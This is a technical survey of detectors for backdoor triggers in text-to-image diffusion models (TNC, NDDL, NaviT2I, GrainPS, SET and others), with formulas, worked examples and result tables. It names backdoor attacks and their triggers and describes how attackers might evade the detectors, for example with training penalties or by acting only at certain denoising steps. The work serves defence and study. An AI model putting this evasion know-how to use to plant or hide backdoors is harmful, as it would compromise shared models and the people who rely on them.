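DAA requires access to attention maps, and a company that sells images from its model may not want to reveal the model's internals. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose that the company keep the model's weights secret but give an outside auditor the noise estimate from every denoising step, along with 500 clean prompts. They call this gray-box access, since it lies between white-box and black-box.

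Their detector, first published in February 2026, uses a measure called Temporal Noise Consistency (TNC), which is the mean squared difference between two successive noise estimates:

TNCₜ = MSE(εₜ, εₜ₋₁)

Here t counts down, so a 50-step run begins with pure noise at t = 50. The detector calculates TNC by subtracting one noise estimate from the other, squaring the difference in every cell and averaging the squares. With a clean prompt, TNC at each step stays within a fairly narrow range. When a backdoor steers the picture toward its target, the noise estimate changes abruptly at some steps and TNC jumps.

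The auditor runs the clean prompts first and records the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of TNC at each step. The limit for that step is

τₜ = μₜ + kₜσₜ

and the detector flags a prompt if TNC exceeds the limit at any step from t = 50 down to t = 20. The multiplier kₜ is 2.5 at the step where clean prompts vary most and 6 at the step where they vary least, with the other steps in between. Suppose that at an early step clean prompts have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004, the largest of any step. The limit there is 0.010 + 2.5 × 0.004, or 0.020. If a later step has a mean of 0.004 and the smallest standard deviation, 0.001, its limit is 0.010. A TNC of 0.015 would be acceptable at the early step but would raise an alarm at the later one.

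The multiplier must be large at many of the steps because the detector checks 31 of them and flags a prompt after a single violation. If TNC followed a bell curve and the steps were independent, a multiplier of 2.5 throughout would flag about 18% of clean prompts. The steps are not actually independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that small fixed multipliers caused false alarms, especially in runs with more denoising steps.

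They tested the detector on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 clean and 500 trigger-bearing prompts for each backdoor:

| Attack | Trigger | Target | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | Fixed image of a hacker | 96.2% | 100% |
| BadT2I | Zero-width space | Patch | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| BadT2I | "I like this photo." | Patch | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| Personalization | New token for a dog toy | Dog toy in place of a dog | 74.9% | 81.3% |
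| EvilEdit | "beautiful dog" | Zebra in place of a dog | 74.4% | 80.4% |
| *Average* | | | 86.1% | 90.8% |

BadT2I was the hardest attack for DAA to detect and is one of the easier ones for TNC, but the two tests used different targets. DAA was tested on swaps between similar objects, while TNC was tested on a patch that looks the same in every image. Forcing the same pixels into every image may disturb the noise estimates in a way that drawing a zebra does not, since the model can already draw zebras. On EvilEdit, which swaps objects in both tests, TNC and DAA-S have almost the same AUROC, about 80%.

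Even that figure may overstate TNC's performance. For EvilEdit, the trigger-bearing prompts all mentioned a beautiful dog, while the clean prompts mentioned no dogs. A detector could earn some of its score by telling pictures with dogs, or in this case zebras, from pictures without them. Clean prompts about ordinary dogs would have made the comparison fairer and shown whether the detector raises false alarms on them. The personalization test has the same weakness.

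The number of denoising steps had little effect on detection accuracy. With BadT2I's zero-width space, accuracy stayed between 93% and 97% in runs of 20 to 500 steps. It was also above 90% with four samplers, the procedures that decide how much noise to remove at each step. The guidance scale, the number s that sets how strongly the prompt influences each noise estimate, mattered much more, and many programs let users change it. When Wang, Gu and colleagues recorded the clean baseline at a scale of 7.5 and then generated images at other scales, detection became much worse, although the backdoor still worked every time. Detection recovered when the baseline and the test used the same scale, so an auditor would need a separate baseline for each guidance scale that users can choose.

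The detector also lost some accuracy on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, where its AUROC was 65.3% on EvilEdit and 82.5% on average. Stable Diffusion 3 estimates a direction of movement instead of the noise, so the researchers compared successive states of the emerging image. They tested only the two BadT2I backdoors on this model, with AUROCs of 83.0% and 92.1%.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested two ways an attacker might evade the detector. In the first, they trained the backdoor with an extra penalty on differences between successive noise estimates. A stronger penalty made the backdoor harder to detect but also spoiled the images, including those from clean prompts, which would make people less likely to use the model. In the second, they confined the BadT2I backdoors to the last 40% of the denoising process, which the detector ignores. These backdoors never worked, which the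 researchers attribute to the late steps only refining details after the picture's layout is settled. When confined to the first 60%, the same backdoors worked every time, and TNC detected them with 93% to 94% accuracy. These tests used only a patch as the target, so an attacker whose target is a fine texture might still be able to use the late steps.

### Learning how clean prompts behave

Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, learns from clean prompts how the whole denoising process usually develops. Across 1,000 clean prompts, the size of the change from step to step followed a similar curve whatever the prompt described. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the next step. A prompt is suspect if generation departs from the prediction.

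NDDL is a white-box detector that reads the cross-attention weights, the emerging image (in compressed form) and the noise estimate at every step. These contain too many numbers to predict one by one, so NDDL reduces them to a short list of summary statistics, r. For attention, r includes how widely attention is spread over the tokens and how much each token receives. For the image and the noise estimate, it includes overall magnitude, the balance between coarse and fine detail, and the change since the previous step.

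The network G takes the current summary and the step number, and predicts how much each figure will change:

r̂ₜ₊₁ = rₜ + G(rₜ, t)

The detector then compares the prediction with what happened:

Eₜ = ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖² / d

where d is the number of figures in the summary. If the summary were a single figure of 5.0 and the network predicted a fall of 0.4, the prediction would be 4.6. An observed value of 4.5 would give an error of 0.01, while a value of 3.6 would give an error of 1.

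NDDL averages the errors within short windows of steps, and the prompt's score S is the highest of these averages. Li and colleagues found that windows worked better than single steps, but that a window covering the full run diluted the anomaly. They set the threshold at the mean score of a separate group of clean prompts plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They needed no trigger-bearing prompts to set the threshold or train the network.

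They also offer a mathematical argument. Let η be the largest error that the network makes in predicting normal behaviour, and let δ be the disturbance that the backdoor adds at some step. A clean prompt then has an error of at most η, and a trigger-bearing one has an error of at least ‖δ‖ − η, so the two ranges can't overlap if ‖δ‖ is more than 2η. This is correct, but it relies on the network staying accurate in states that a backdoor has already disturbed, and the network wasn't trained on any such states. The argument also doesn't establish whether real backdoors cause a disturbance that large.

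The test included two newer attacks, MasqLoRA and STEBA. MasqLoRA disguises a backdoor as a harmless LoRA add-on. STEBA plants backdoors up to 15 times faster than ordinary training, according to *STEDiff* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The same paper introduced STEDF, the detector that was NDDL's strongest competitor.

Pan and colleagues observed that planting a backdoor leaves an unusual build-up in some of the model's weights, and that only some denoising steps matter much for planting it. STEDF looks for both patterns, and they report a detection rate of up to 99.8%. It is unclear whether STEDF counts as a prompt detector. A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so checking them can reveal a tampered model but not a trigger-bearing prompt. Only the part of STEDF that looks across denoising steps could distinguish between prompts. Li and colleagues describe STEDF as a way to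 distinguish malicious models from harmless ones, but they include it in their comparison of prompt detectors.

For each attack, they used 1,000 clean and 1,000 trigger-bearing prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.5:

| Attack | Trigger | NDDL accuracy | NDDL AUROC | STEDF accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Zero-width space or sentence | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
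| MasqLoRA | "cool car" | 98.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| Rickrolling | Cyrillic o | 98.2% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| STEBA | "A Object:" | 96.8% | 97.0% | 89.3% |

These results are much better than those of DAA or TNC, particularly on EvilEdit, but there are reasons for caution. The same study reports an accuracy of 85.3% for T2IShield on EvilEdit, while Wang, Gu and colleagues measured about 50%, so the prompts in NDDL's test may have been easier to tell apart. The AUROCs are also surprisingly close to the accuracies. A detector with a graded score usually has a noticeably higher AUROC than accuracy, as TNC does on every attack. Calculating the AUROC from yes-or-no decisions would make the two equal, but the AUROC would then not measure the detector's performance at other thresholds.

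NDDL's results also conflict with TNC's on which steps to examine. For BadT2I, Li and colleagues found the clearest signal in steps 16 to 30 and the weakest in steps 1 to 15. They think the trigger has not yet had much effect in the early steps. Wang, Gu and colleagues found most of the abnormal noise early in the process, and DAA relies entirely on the first few steps.

The noise results are even harder to reconcile. NDDL's noise figures include the size of the change between successive estimates, which is nearly what TNC measures. Yet with its noise figures alone, NDDL's accuracy on BadT2I was 58.7%, compared with more than 90% for TNC. Attention alone reached 63.5% and the emerging image alone 59.5%, but all three together reached 99%. TNC may do better than NDDL's noise figures because it checks each step against a limit for that step, whereas NDDL combines the change with other figures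 and averages over several steps, which could hide a brief jump. Differences between the backdoored models could also contribute.

### Finding the trigger with low-meaning words

Once NDDL has flagged a prompt, it looks for the trigger by replacing one token at a time with words that carry little meaning, such as "the", "of", "with" and "some". It first tries these words in clean prompts and discards any that change the score much. It then calculates, for each token in the suspicious prompt,

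Cᵢ = S(original prompt) − median of S(prompt with token i replaced)

The median covers all the replacement words, so a single odd result has little effect. A token counts as part of the trigger if removing it lowers the score by more than a threshold.

Suppose "latte man near beach" has a score of 8. If replacing "latte" with three different words gives scores of 2, 3 and 4, the median is 3 and C is 5. If replacing "beach" gives 7, 8 and 8, C is 0. The search therefore identifies "latte".

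This approach suits multi-word triggers better than T2IShield's method of halving the prompt. If the trigger is "cool car", replacing either word should break it, so both words get a high C value. Li and colleagues report that the search found every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with one-token triggers, 98.5% with multi-token triggers and 96.0% with special characters.

For whole-sentence triggers, the figure was 89.2%. The backdoor may still work without some of the words in "I like this photo.", and replacing those words would not lower the score. The word "this" is also on the list of replacements, so exchanging it for "the" barely changes the sentence. Each replacement requires another partial or complete run of the model. A ten-token prompt with nine replacement words needs 90 runs, so the search is practical only for prompts that the detector has already flagged.

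### Fitting on attacks or on clean prompts

DAA needs trigger-bearing examples to choose its threshold, while TNC and NDDL need only clean prompts. That is a considerable advantage for a defender who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect. Clean prompts also let the defender estimate the false-positive rate before deploying the detector, but not how many triggers it will miss.

Detectors fitted only on clean data still depend partly on known attacks, because their designers used those attacks to make other choices. Wang, Gu and colleagues chose to monitor the first 60% of the denoising process after seeing where the backdoors in their experiments caused jumps. Li and colleagues compared window lengths and denoising stages by how well BadT2I could be detected with each. These detectors could miss a backdoor that acts at different steps or affects a quantity they don't measure.

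A clean baseline also describes one model under particular conditions, so a harmless change can look like an attack, as with TNC and the guidance scale. Unusual prompts could cause the same problem, since neither detector can tell a backdoor from an innocent request unlike anything in the baseline. DAA's fitted threshold did carry over to two related models. Wang and colleagues fitted it on Stable Diffusion v1.4, then moved a Rickrolling text encoder into those models, where DAA-S still had an F1 and AUROC above 90% without refitting.

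None of these studies compares DAA with TNC or NDDL on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference in their results comes from the fitting. But a defender could use DAA's score with a threshold set from clean prompts, for instance by flagging any prompt that scores below the 5th percentile of clean scores. On IBA, where DAA-S ranks the prompts almost perfectly, this should catch most of the triggers that the published threshold handles badly. It would not help much with BadT2I's object swaps, where clean and trigger-bearing scores are mixed together.

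## Testing the influence of each word

A trigger is usually a small part of the prompt that has a large effect on the picture. One way to find it is to remove the words one at a time and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. NDDL does this only for prompts it has already flagged, because each word tested needs another run of the model. NaviT2I (Zhai et al., ICCV 2025) runs only the first denoising step each time, so it can test every prompt this way. GrainPS (Xu et al., 2025) skips denoising and checks whether any word distorts the meaning of the words that name objects.

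### What masking a trigger does

Zhai and colleagues started with a rough measure called neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output is above a set level. They masked one token at a time in 500 prompts, using models with four different backdoors, and recorded how much coverage changed at each denoising step. Masking the trigger changed coverage much more than masking a word in a clean prompt did, and the difference was clearest in the first steps. They named this pattern Early-step Activation Variation.

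Masking ordinary words in trigger-bearing prompts changed almost nothing with Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, as trigger dominance predicts. With BadT2I and EvilEdit, the ordinary words kept some of their influence. The trigger still had more, but by a smaller margin.

### How NaviT2I scores a prompt

NaviT2I ignores stopwords, very common words such as "a", "in" and "the". Zhai and colleagues argue that these appear in too many clean prompts to be useful as triggers. For each remaining token, the detector makes a copy of the prompt with that token replaced by a blank padding token. It runs the original and all the copies through the first denoising step, starting from the same noise, and compares the outputs of every layer in the denoising network.

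For most layers, including the attention layers, the difference is

δₗ = (1/(N·d)) · ‖Aₗ(c) − Aₗ(cₖ)‖₁

Here c is the original prompt, cₖ is the copy with token k masked, and Aₗ is the output of layer l, a table with N rows and d columns. δₗ is the average absolute difference between the entries of the tables for c and cₖ. For convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the image and output a stack of grids, the detector averages each grid and then compares the averages. The total activation change, δ(c, cₖ), is the sum of δₗ over all layers.

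The detector then divides this total by the distance between the two text embeddings:

Vₖ = δ(c, cₖ) / ‖T(c) − T(cₖ)‖₂

The division matters because some words that aren't triggers also have a large effect. Masking "dog" in a prompt about a dog should change the activations a lot in any model, but it also changes the meaning of the text, so the embedding changes a lot too. Masking a trigger changes the activations more than expected from the change in the embedding. The table shows invented figures for the prompt "latte dog chasing a red ball in the park", where "latte" is the trigger.

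| Masked word | Activation change | Embedding shift | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| chasing | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| red | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| ball | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| park | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| latte | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Going by activation change alone, "latte" is level with "dog" and "ball". After the division it stands out clearly.

The prompt's score is the largest value divided by the mean of the values below the 75th percentile. In this example the 75th percentile is about 1.18, which excludes 1.2 and 3.0. The other four values have a mean of 1.0, so the score is 3.0. If "latte" were an ordinary word with a value of 1.05, the largest value would be 1.2, the mean of the lower values would be about 0.99, and the score would be about 1.2. NaviT2I flags a prompt if its score is unusually high for a clean prompt.

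A trigger with several tokens can raise the average, and leaving out the top quarter of values prevents this. The choice made little difference, though. Zhai and colleagues tried four versions of the average, including one that left nothing out, and the mean AUROC stayed between 96.0% and 96.3%. Measuring changes layer by layer mattered much more, since a detector based on changes in neuron coverage instead reached only 71.1%.

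Their experiments also varied the layers and the denoising step, but not the division by the embedding shift, so it is hard to say how much the division contributes. It could even hurt detection of Rickrolling, because that backdoor is in the text encoder, and masking the trigger may move the embedding a long way and shrink the trigger's value. The results for Rickrolling are nevertheless almost perfect.

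### Why the first step is enough

The practical reason for using the first step is cost, because reaching a later step means running all the earlier ones. Zhai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which is a limit on how much the noise estimate can differ between two prompts c and c′:

‖ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t, c′)‖₂ ≤ O((1/α) · exp(−1/(2σₜ²)))

The emerging image xₜ is the same on both sides, σₜ is the amount of noise left in it, and O means "up to a constant factor". The exponential shrinks quickly as the noise falls, from about 0.61 when σₜ is 1 to about 0.14 at 0.5 and 0.000004 at 0.2.

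The proof is for a model trained perfectly on a finite set of images. Its prediction of the finished image is a weighted average of those images, with more weight on images that are close to the current state and fit the prompt. When there is a lot of noise, many images are about equally close, so the prompt determines which of them get the most weight. When there is little noise, one image is much closer than the rest and gets nearly all the weight, regardless of the prompt.

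This relies on strong assumptions. Training must have reached the lowest possible error, which is doubtful for any real model and more so for one that an attacker has edited directly. Every prompt must also give every image a probability of at least α and at most 1 − α, so "boats on a lake" must have some chance of producing a portrait of Rick Astley. Since the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1, α can't be larger than one divided by the number of images. For a real training set, 1/α is therefore enormous, and the noise must be very low before the limit is useful.

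The theorem also gives only an upper limit. It implies that the text has little influence late in the process, but it doesn't establish that the first step is the best one to measure, or that a trigger will have more influence there than other words.

The experiments are better evidence. Zhai and colleagues switched between a clean and a trigger-bearing prompt partway through a 50-step run, using BadT2I and Rickrolling models. The picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt had fewer steps. Detection also gradually worsened as they took activations from later steps.

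Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern with NDDL, which detected BadT2I worst in the first 15 steps. The findings are compatible because the detectors make different comparisons. NDDL checks whether a single run of the prompt looks normal. NaviT2I compares two runs that start from identical noise, so any difference at the first step must come from the masked word, and even a small effect is measurable.

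### How well NaviT2I worked

Zhai and colleagues tested eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each backdoor, they used 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, and put the trigger in half of them. The last column gives the AUROC of T2IShield's covariance test on the same prompts.

| Attack | Trigger | Target | NaviT2I AUROC | NaviT2I accuracy | T2IShield AUROC |
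|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Look-alike character | Whole image | 99.9% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Rickrolling | Look-alike character | Style | 99.8% | 91.8% | 80.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | "kitty" | Whole image | 98.9% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | Whole image | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| BadT2I | Zero-width space | Patch | 97.0% | 91.4% | 62.1% |
| BadT2I | "I like this photo." | Patch | 89.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
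| Personalization | "* car" | Chow Chow | 99.8% | 95.6% | 68.5% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | Zebra | 85.5% | 71.7% | 57.8% |
| *Average* | | | 96.3% | 89.3% | 78.0% |

NaviT2I's biggest advantage is on backdoors that change only a patch, an object or the style, where there is no reason to expect the attention maps to become alike. For EvilEdit and personalization, all 1,000 captions mentioned a cat or a car, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting the subject. But Zhai and colleagues kept only the trigger-bearing captions that set off these two backdoors, which probably made the test somewhat easier.

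EvilEdit may be the hardest to detect this way because its trigger may have no more influence than an ordinary noun. Masking "beautiful" turns the zebra back into a cat, while masking "cat" in a clean prompt removes the animal from the text.

Like NDDL's search, masking one token at a time still works on triggers that need all their tokens. For example, NaviT2I detects the two-token trigger "Mignneko" almost perfectly. It does less well on "I like this photo.", possibly because the backdoor still works with a word missing. That backdoor also activated on 7% of clean prompts, which Zhai and colleagues think makes it less practical for an attacker.

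NaviT2I can also locate a trigger, since the word with the highest value is probably part of it. In tests for Li and colleagues' NDDL study, this approach recovered the complete trigger in 96.8% of prompts with one-token or multi-token triggers, but in only 81.5% of those with whole-sentence triggers.

Zhai and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the backdoor to keep the activation change small. They added a penalty on this change to BadT2I's training. With strong penalties the model produced only noise, and with moderate ones the backdoor was unreliable and also fired on clean prompts. When the penalty was weak enough for the backdoor to work, the detector's AUROC was still about 94% to 96%, compared with 97% without a penalty. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

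### GrainPS: words that distort an object's meaning

Xu and colleagues start from object words, such as "cat" or "store", which determine the main content of the picture. In an untampered model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar keys and values in the cross-attention layers, because both describe a cat. In a model with EvilEdit's backdoor, their keys and values are far apart. Xu and colleagues found similar shifts with Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and personalization backdoors, and call such a shift semantics misalignment.

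GrainPS uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to label the parts of speech and pick out the object words. It pairs every word in the prompt with every object word, so a prompt with eight words, three of them object words, gives 24 pairs. It then feeds each pair to the text encoder as a short text of its own, does the same with the object word alone, and compares the results in each cross-attention layer:

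Sim = (W·c_pair · W·c_object) / (‖W·c_pair‖ ‖W·c_object‖)

Here c_pair and c_object are the two text embeddings, and W stands for the matrices that turn an embedding into keys and values. The formula gives the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. GrainPS averages this similarity over all layers.

A low similarity can be innocent. "Motorcycle store" is quite different from "store" in any model, because "motorcycle" really does change which kind of store it is. To allow for this, GrainPS makes the same comparison in BERT, a separate language model that the attacker has not touched, and subtracts:

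SA = Sim(image model) − Sim(BERT)

SA is the semantics alignment score. It is low when a word changes an object's meaning more in the image model than it does in BERT. With invented figures:

| Pair | Image model | Similarity in image model | Similarity in BERT | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful cat | Untampered | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| motorcycle store | Untampered | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
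| beautiful cat | Backdoored | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

The similarities in the image model are almost the same for the benign "motorcycle store" and the backdoored "beautiful cat", so only the subtraction distinguishes them.

A pair is suspicious if its SA is below −0.29. Xu and colleagues obtained this threshold by scoring the pairs from 1,000 clean prompts and averaging the lowest 5% of the scores. GrainPS then counts how many object words each word distorts, and a suspicious pair counts double if the two words are next to each other in the prompt. It flags the prompt, and names the word as the trigger, if the count reaches a limit of 2. (The published rule says that the count must exceed 2, but "beautiful" next to "cat" scores exactly 2, so the good results on EvilEdit suggest that 2 is enough.)

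The counting rule prevents a single odd pairing from raising an alarm. When Xu and colleagues flagged a prompt after a single suspicious pair, F1 on EvilEdit dropped from 83.6% to 73.7%. Removing only the comparison with BERT lowered it to 79.4%.

GrainPS was tested on four attacks in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with six backdoored models per attack, and 300 clean and 300 trigger-bearing prompts per model.

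| Attack | Precision | Recall | Detection F1 | Trigger-location F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.1% | 94.5% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| VillanDiffusion | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Personalization | 91.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| EvilEdit | 84.0% | 90.6% | 86.9% | 83.6% |

The location figures are nearly as high as the detection figures because GrainPS identifies a particular word whenever it flags a prompt. On the same prompts, T2IShield had a detection F1 of 20.4% for personalization and 36.0% for EvilEdit.

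Every comparison in GrainPS involves an object word. A prompt such as "mysterious and beautiful" has none, so there are no pairs to score and the prompt passes, whatever the model would draw. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from the rule. One object word can also be too few. In "anonymous, a smiling man", VillanDiffusion's trigger "anonymous" can distort only "man". The two words aren't adjacent, so the count is 1 and the prompt passes.

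### Results from another team

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested both detectors on 15 backdoor settings, with 500 clean and 500 trigger-bearing prompts for each model. It set the thresholds separately for each attack, using another 1,000 clean prompts. NaviT2I caught an average of 68.1% of the trigger-bearing prompts, with a false-positive rate of 10.3%, and GrainPS caught 36.9%, with a false-positive rate of 11.1%. The table gives the share of trigger-bearing prompts caught for some of the attacks that the two original studies also used.

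| Attack | NaviT2I | GrainPS |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole image | 100% | 58.2% |
| VillanDiffusion, multi-token trigger | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | 94.8% | 17.2% |
| Personalization | 100% | 37.8% |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 69.0% | 38.4% |
| EvilEdit | 32.2% | 20.2% |

NaviT2I's results rank the attacks in much the same order as in its own study, with EvilEdit again near the bottom. GrainPS does far worse than Xu and colleagues reported, even on the same types of attack, and its score on EvilEdit drops from 91% to 20%. Liu and Zhang were testing a competing detector of their own, but that alone does not explain such a large drop. Differences in the prompts, triggers or thresholds may account for some of it.

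NaviT2I's results for EvilEdit also vary widely. Its AUROC was 85.5% in the original study, 73.4% in Liu and Zhang's and 95.5% in Li and colleagues' NDDL study. The last two studies both tested rival detectors, so favouring one's own method can't fully explain the differences.

Liu and Zhang's tests also show that a harmless word can look like a trigger. Many LoRA add-ons have an activation word, which users type to get the advertised character or style. Like a trigger, it can be one short word with a large effect on the picture. Liu and Zhang included these words in the clean prompts for their LoRA tests. In one setting, where the attacker used common keywords as triggers, NaviT2I's AUROC was 50.0%, the same as guessing. The activation words may have made clean prompts score as high as trigger-bearing ones. NaviT2I still did well on another LoRA attack, which changed the picture's style.

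### Triggers that no single word carries

Both detectors work best when one word has an unusual effect. An implicit trigger, such as IBA's sentence structure, need not contain such a word. When NaviT2I masks one word, the others stay in place and preserve much of the structure. If the backdoor still activates in every masked copy, no word appears responsible for it. GrainPS passes the words to the model in pairs, so the model never receives the sentence structure that activates the backdoor during the test. It also never receives a long trigger phrase or sentence that works only when complete.

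The trigger can also be a meaning that several words express together, as in the semantic-level attack. Suppose the backdoor needs four words, and masking any one of them disables it. All four then have high values, perhaps 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. NaviT2I divides the highest value by 2.9, the mean of the values below the 75th percentile, and gets a score of about 1.07, which is lower than the 1.2 of the clean example above. If the backdoor still works when any one word is masked, none of the values has to be high.

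The published results are consistent with this reasoning. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports about 50% accuracy for NaviT2I on both IBA and the paper's own attack. Liu and Zhang found that NaviT2I caught 27.6% of the semantic triggers and GrainPS caught 2.4%.

Liu and Zhang's own detector also scores individual tokens, yet it caught every semantic trigger in their test, with a false-positive rate of 5%. It compares the suspicious model with the clean model from which the attacker started. For each token, it calculates

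S = median over layers of ‖ΔW_K·h‖ · ‖ΔW_V·h‖

where ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the differences between the two models' key and value matrices, and h is the token's embedding in the context of the full prompt. If the attacker altered the text encoder, the detector also measures how far the token's embedding has moved. The prompt's score is the highest for any token.

This probably works better for two reasons. Each embedding reflects the surrounding words, so it can carry information about meaning spread across the sentence. The detector also compares the score with those of other prompts, without dividing by the values of other words in the same prompt, so a trigger that raises every word's value still gives a high score. But the detector needs a copy of the exact clean model, which a defender may not have if the uploader does not reveal where the model came from.

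*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li et al.) aims to detect natural-sounding triggers without a clean copy. It leaves the prompt's words unchanged and changes how strongly the model attends to them.

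## Rescaling attention to expose a trigger

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li et al., April 2026) introduced a detector called SET. (This is not the NDDL group, whose first author is also called Li.) Like NaviT2I, SET disturbs the model and measures the reaction, but it runs the complete prompt each time, with stronger or weaker attention. A trigger in the sentence's structure therefore stays intact during the test, which is a good reason to expect SET to do better on implicit triggers.

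The idea comes from defences for image classifiers. *SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the predicted label changes. Images with a trigger keep their label more often than clean ones. *IBD-PSC* (2024) instead amplifies some of the classifier's parameters and checks whether its confidence in the label drops. A text-to-image model produces no label, so Li and colleagues measure how the output of the cross-attention layers changes.

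### Weaker and stronger attention

SET multiplies the cross-attention scores, S = QKᵀ/√d, by a factor λ before the softmax, so each layer's output, or response, becomes

R(λ) = softmax(λS) · V

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary response. The table shows one region of the image and two invented prompts with three tokens each. The clean prompt has scores of 2, 1 and 0. The trigger-bearing prompt has scores of 6, 0 and 0, so the trigger "latte" gets nearly all the attention. To keep the arithmetic simple, each token's value is a single number: 3 for the first, 1 for the second and 0 for the third.

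| Prompt | λ | Shares of attention | Response | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | boats 40%, lake 33%, on 27% | 1.534 | 0.50 |
| | 1 | boats 67%, lake 24%, on 9% | 2.240 | |
| | 7 | boats 99.9%, lake 0.1%, on 0% | 2.998 | 0.57 |
| Trigger-bearing | 0.2 | latte 62%, man 19%, beach 19% | 2.060 | 0.86 |
| | 1 | latte 99.5%, man 0.2%, beach 0.2% | 2.988 | |
| | 7 | latte 100%, man 0%, beach 0% | 3.000 | under 0.001 |

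A factor of 0.2 flattens attention, and a factor of 7 gives almost all of it to the highest-scoring token. In this example, flattening affects the trigger-bearing prompt more than the clean one, because the other words regain some influence. The higher factor hardly affects the trigger-bearing prompt, because "latte" already had nearly all the attention.

Li and colleagues plotted the change for clean and trigger-bearing prompts in models with Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, IBA and BadT2I backdoors. In all four, the two groups followed different curves over the denoising steps, a pattern the researchers call Cross-Attention Scaling Response Divergence. At one point they describe the changes for trigger-bearing prompts as larger and less regular, but they also say that the direction of the difference depends on the attack. Flagging every prompt that changes a lot would therefore miss some backdoors,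 and SET instead learns the region where clean prompts normally fall.

### From responses to a decision

SET runs the prompt normally for five denoising steps and records the cross-attention responses. It then repeats those steps with the scaling factor λ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. It uses only the 16×16 cross-attention layers in the UNet's downsampling and upsampling blocks. For each combination of factor, step and layer, it computes the mean squared difference between the scaled and normal responses. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has five such layers, which would give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 numbers per prompt.

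During the scaled runs, SET also multiplies the scores in the self-attention layers, where regions of the image attend to one another instead of to words. This helps the disturbance spread through the image, although SET does not measure anything in those layers.

The defender needs a set of clean prompts, and Li and colleagues used 1,000. SET standardizes each number by subtracting its mean over the clean prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. A small neural network, the encoder, processes each layer's numbers separately, combines the results using their mean and standard deviation across layers, and outputs a short list of numbers, z, which is the prompt's position in a new space.

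SET then fits a sphere around the clean prompts in that space. For the centre c, it averages their positions, discards the few prompts that lie farthest away, and averages again. The centre stays fixed while SET trains the encoder and chooses the radius R to minimise

R² + (1/(νN)) · Σᵢ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²)

where N is the number of clean prompts. The first term favours a small sphere, and the second penalises each prompt outside it according to how far out it lies. Li and colleagues took this soft-boundary method from earlier work on anomaly detection, including that of Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*. As *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) explains, a fixed centre away from zero prevents a useless solution in which the encoder sets all its weights to zero and the sphere collapses to a point.

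The number ν sets roughly what share of the clean prompts may stay outside the sphere. Suppose ν is 0.05 and N is 1,000, so νN is 50. If 80 prompts are outside, raising R² by a small amount adds that amount to the first term but takes 80/50, or 1.6 times as much, off the second, so the sphere should grow. If only 30 are outside, the second term falls by only 0.6 times as much as the first rises, so the sphere should shrink. The two terms balance when about 50 prompts, or 5%, are outside. Someone still has to choose ν, which works much like a manual threshold, although Li and colleagues stress that SET fits its radius to the data and needs no such threshold.

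For a new prompt, SET calculates s = ‖z − c‖² and flags the prompt if s is greater than R². If the centre is at (1, 2) and R² is 4, a prompt at (2, 3) has a score of 2 and passes. Prompts at (4, 2) and (−2, 2) both have a score of 9, so SET flags both, although they lie on opposite sides of the centre.

This handles differences in either direction. However, the encoder is trained only on clean prompts, so the objective pulls those towards the centre but doesn't push trigger-bearing ones away. The encoder could then learn to ignore the differences that a trigger causes.

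### What the theorem establishes

Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a single layer at a single denoising step. Let D(λ) be the squared change in the response, averaged over a group of prompts. When λ is close to 1,

D(λ) ≈ Γ · (λ − 1)²

The coefficient Γ sets how sharply the curve bends upward as λ moves away from 1. If clean and trigger-bearing prompts have different values of Γ, their average curves differ for every λ close enough, but not equal, to 1.

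For a single region and two tokens, with scores a and b, attention shares p₁ and p₂, and values v₁ and v₂, the coefficient is

Γ = [p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)]²

Γ is zero if one token has all the attention, if the scores are equal, or if the values are equal. A backdoor could change any of these quantities, so it is reasonable to expect a trigger to affect Γ.

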